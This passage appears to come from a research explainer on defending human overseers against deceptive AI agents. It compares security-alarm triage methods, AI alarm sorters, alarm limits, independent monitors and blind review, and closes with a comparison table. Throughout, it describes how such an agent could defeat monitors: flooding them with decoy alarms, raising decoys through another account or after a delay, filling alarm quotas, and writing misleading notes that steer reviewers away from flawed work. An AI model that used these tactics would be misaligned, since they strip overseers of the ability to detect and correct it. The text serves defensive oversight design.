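The improvement was large where attacks were rarest. In one dataset, 44 of 9,186 alarms were real, and the method ranked 43 of them in the top 10%, compared with about 29 when ranking by severity. In another, 51 of 1,819 alarms were real, and the method ranked 50 of them in the top 10%, compared with about 8. The method needs no training data, and a desktop computer can score hundreds of alarms a second. But an analyst reviewing the top 10% of the larger dataset would still have to check more than 900 alarms, fewer than 5% of which are real.

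Seven of the datasets came from test networks with simulated users. The eighth recorded real activity at a company, but the researchers simulated the attack. None of the eight tested a deliberate decoy. Uetz and colleagues consider an attacker who bombards a web server while moving quietly through another part of the network, and argue that this tactic would work just as well against a team without risk scores.

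That may be too optimistic. Bursts of varied alarms score higher, so a noisy decoy could rise above the real alarm, whereas random selection would treat both alike. But if the overseer groups alarms by account, an AI agent would face an obstacle that the attacker in their example does not. Its decoys would also raise the scores of its other alarms from around the same time, including any alarm about its real wrongdoing. The agent would have to trigger the decoys through another account, or wait a day or more after them before acting.

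Overseers should also check how a detector's designers count its successes. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) examined one detector with a reported precision of 94%. Only seven of its 994 alarms pointed at something its designers had labelled as part of an attack, which is a precision of less than 1%. The reported figure was higher because the scoring rule also gave credit for things close to an attack.

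### AI systems that sort alarms

An AI system can investigate each alarm and pass only the serious ones to a person. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,247 alarms from a simulated company network, 225 of them related to an attack. The AI could search the network's records before dismissing an alarm or sending it to an analyst.

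Five common ways of organising the AI's reasoning missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alarms. The AI often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, although it could have searched in the wrong place. Under four of the five methods, it dismissed at least 88% of the attack alarms when its search found nothing. Having the AI review its own work made the results worse. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132.

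The researchers then built a system that separates these tasks. One AI agent gathers evidence and commits to a proposed decision. A second agent challenges that decision using the same evidence, but without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A judge then decides or asks for more evidence. The judge can dismiss an alarm only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the search was thorough enough.

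This system missed 3.1% of the attack alarms and sent 18.4% of all alarms to analysts, including only about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. It cost about $0.11 per alarm. If an overseer could get the same performance in the worked example, she would see about one false alarm instead of 50, and her chance of catching the bad item would rise from 16% to about 78%. Sorting the alarms would cost less than $6, which changes the balance of resources that decided the result in the 2018 simulation.

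There are several reasons to expect less in practice:

- All but five of the attack alarms came from two kinds of scanning. The system missed four of the other five, including all three from a different kind of scan.
- The results depended heavily on the underlying model. On a smaller set of alarms, one small model matched the main results, while another of similar size missed more than 90% of the attacks.
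- The researchers tested a second attack scenario, where the system caught 19 of 20 attack alarms, but it came from the same family of simulated networks.
- Nobody tried to fool the system. An agent that knew how it worked could design decoys that deserve a person's attention, or leave harmless-looking evidence around its real wrongdoing.

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alarms and found persistent gaps in testing against opponents who adapt. Only a few of the studies had evidence from working security teams.

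Using an AI to sort alarms does not help catch an agent that raises none. It could help against misdirection if the AI also investigated the agent's recommendations, but the study did not test this.

### Limits on alarms

The simplest defence against a flood is to limit how many alarms one agent can raise. But if the limit discards extra alarms, a deceptive agent could fill its quota with harmless ones and then act freely.

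A better rule would be to stop the agent when it reaches the limit. Suppose the overseer in the worked example holds back any batch with more than 15 alarms. The agent can then add at most nine, since there are already five honest false alarms and the bad item may raise one too. With ten checks for 15 alarms, the overseer catches the bad item 53% of the time instead of 16%. Claude Code has a limit of this kind, bringing in a person after a set number of blocks, although Anthropic did not present it as a defence against floods.

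An overseer could also refuse to approve anything until she has checked every alarm. At ten checks a day, 51 alarms would take six days, but her chance of catching the bad item would return to 80%. This works only if the agent needs her approval and the work can be delayed that long.

Only argument and arithmetic support the use of limits that stop the agent. The main drawback of these limits is that they also stop honest agents whose false alarms come in bunches, like those at the company that sold drop tables. They don't protect against misdirection, which may take only one note.

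### Evidence the agent does not control

Jones's advice to open more channels of information applies to both strategies. If an agent can flood one monitor but cannot influence another, the overseer can start with the items that both have flagged. Suppose each monitor catches 80% of bad items, the second raises five false alarms, and their mistakes are independent. After the flood, both would flag the bad item 64% of the time, and they would have only two or three false alarms in common. A second monitor could also give the overseer a reason to look somewhere the agent did not recommend.

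Independence between investigations is hard to achieve. Tsegai and colleagues tested five methods, one of which ran three separate investigations with the same AI model and took a majority vote. It missed 54% of the attack alarms, more than the best single investigation. Different methods did make different mistakes, even with the same model. Between them, the five methods flagged 88% of the attacks, compared with 60% for the best method alone. But an overseer who followed up every alarm that any method flagged would also have had to review 143 harmless ones.

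The success of the variety signal in risk scores also supports using independent sources, since several kinds of alarm together are better evidence than many of one kind. But those alarms often come from one detection system, and an agent might be able to set off several kinds at once. None of the studies covered here tests whether independent sources defeat a deceiver who is trying to corrupt them, so the case for this design rests mostly on argument.

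### Reviewers who do not see the agent's account

A recommendation cannot misdirect a reviewer who chooses which files to open before reading it. In the online shop, a believable note about three harmless files cut the reviewer's chance of opening the flawed file from 50% to 5%. If she chooses her three files first, her chance stays at 50%.

However, she loses an honest agent's help. An agent that really struggled with the login code may know better than she does where the mistakes are. She could read the note after choosing her files and add a check if it raises something new, or a second reviewer could work without the note. Either way, the agent would still influence what she sees, because it wrote the comments and tests as well as the code.

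The closest test used an AI challenger that could not see the first agent's private reasoning. Removing the challenger barely changed the system's accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant in a test on 300 alarms. Including it more than doubled the text the models had to process. Removing the separate judge did measurable harm. But the challenger still saw the first agent's conclusion and evidence, so it was never fully independent, and the first agent was not trying to mislead it. The auditing experiment suggests that a warning can change how people search, but it did not test whether hiding the warning until later would help. The case for this design therefore also rests mainly on argument.

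### Reviewing complete logs later

An alarm can be easier to judge once the overseer knows what happened next. Uetz and colleagues found some evidence of this by comparing two versions of their risk scores. A real alarm had a 92% chance of ranking above a false one when the program could use alarms from before and after the one it was scoring, but only a 75% chance when it could use just the earlier ones. Waiting as little as half an hour gave the program some of the later information.

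A longer delay could also let the overseer return to the alarms she skipped during a flood. She can also compare months of an agent's recommendations with the flaws that people later found, which could reveal misdirection that no single review would expose. The logs must be complete, and the agent must not be able to change them. The alarm-sorting system of Tsegai and colleagues kept such a log of its own investigations, and its agents could add entries but not overwrite them.

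None of these studies tested later review against an agent that planted false leads, so its value against either strategy is inferred from the timing result. Later review also comes too late to stop an agent from stealing records or deleting backups. It is best used for work the overseer can still undo, such as code she has approved but not yet released.

### How the designs compare

| Design | False-alarm strategy | Misdirection | Concealment | Main cost | Evidence |
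|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Little or no help | Small chance each time, which grows with repetition | Small chance each time | Fewer checks for alarms, unless some are spare | Arithmetic only |
| Random order with budgets for each type | Helps if the agent floods the wrong type, but can backfire | Helps if the agent cannot influence the draw | Stops the agent relying on low-priority alarms | Severe alarms sometimes wait | Simulated attackers who could not plant decoys |
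| Spare capacity | Works if it exceeds the added alarms | No help | No help | Extra staff | Simulation with deliberate floods |
| Risk scores | Good at ranking ordinary false alarms | May favour a noisy decoy | Helps only if something raises an alarm | Very little computing | Eight datasets, no decoys |
| AI sorting | Good at removing ordinary false alarms | Untested | Helps only if something raises an alarm | About $0.11 per alarm, plus analysts' time | 1,247 alarms, no decoys |
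| Limits that stop the agent | Should work well | No help | No help | Interrupts honest agents | Argument only |
| Independent evidence | Should help if the agent cannot influence it | Should help | Should help | Another monitor or data source | Mostly argument |
| Choosing checks before reading the agent's account | No help | Should work well | No help | Delays or loses honest advice | Mostly argument |
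| Later review of complete logs | Should recover skipped alarms | Should reveal repeated false leads | May help | Harm may already be done | Mostly argument |
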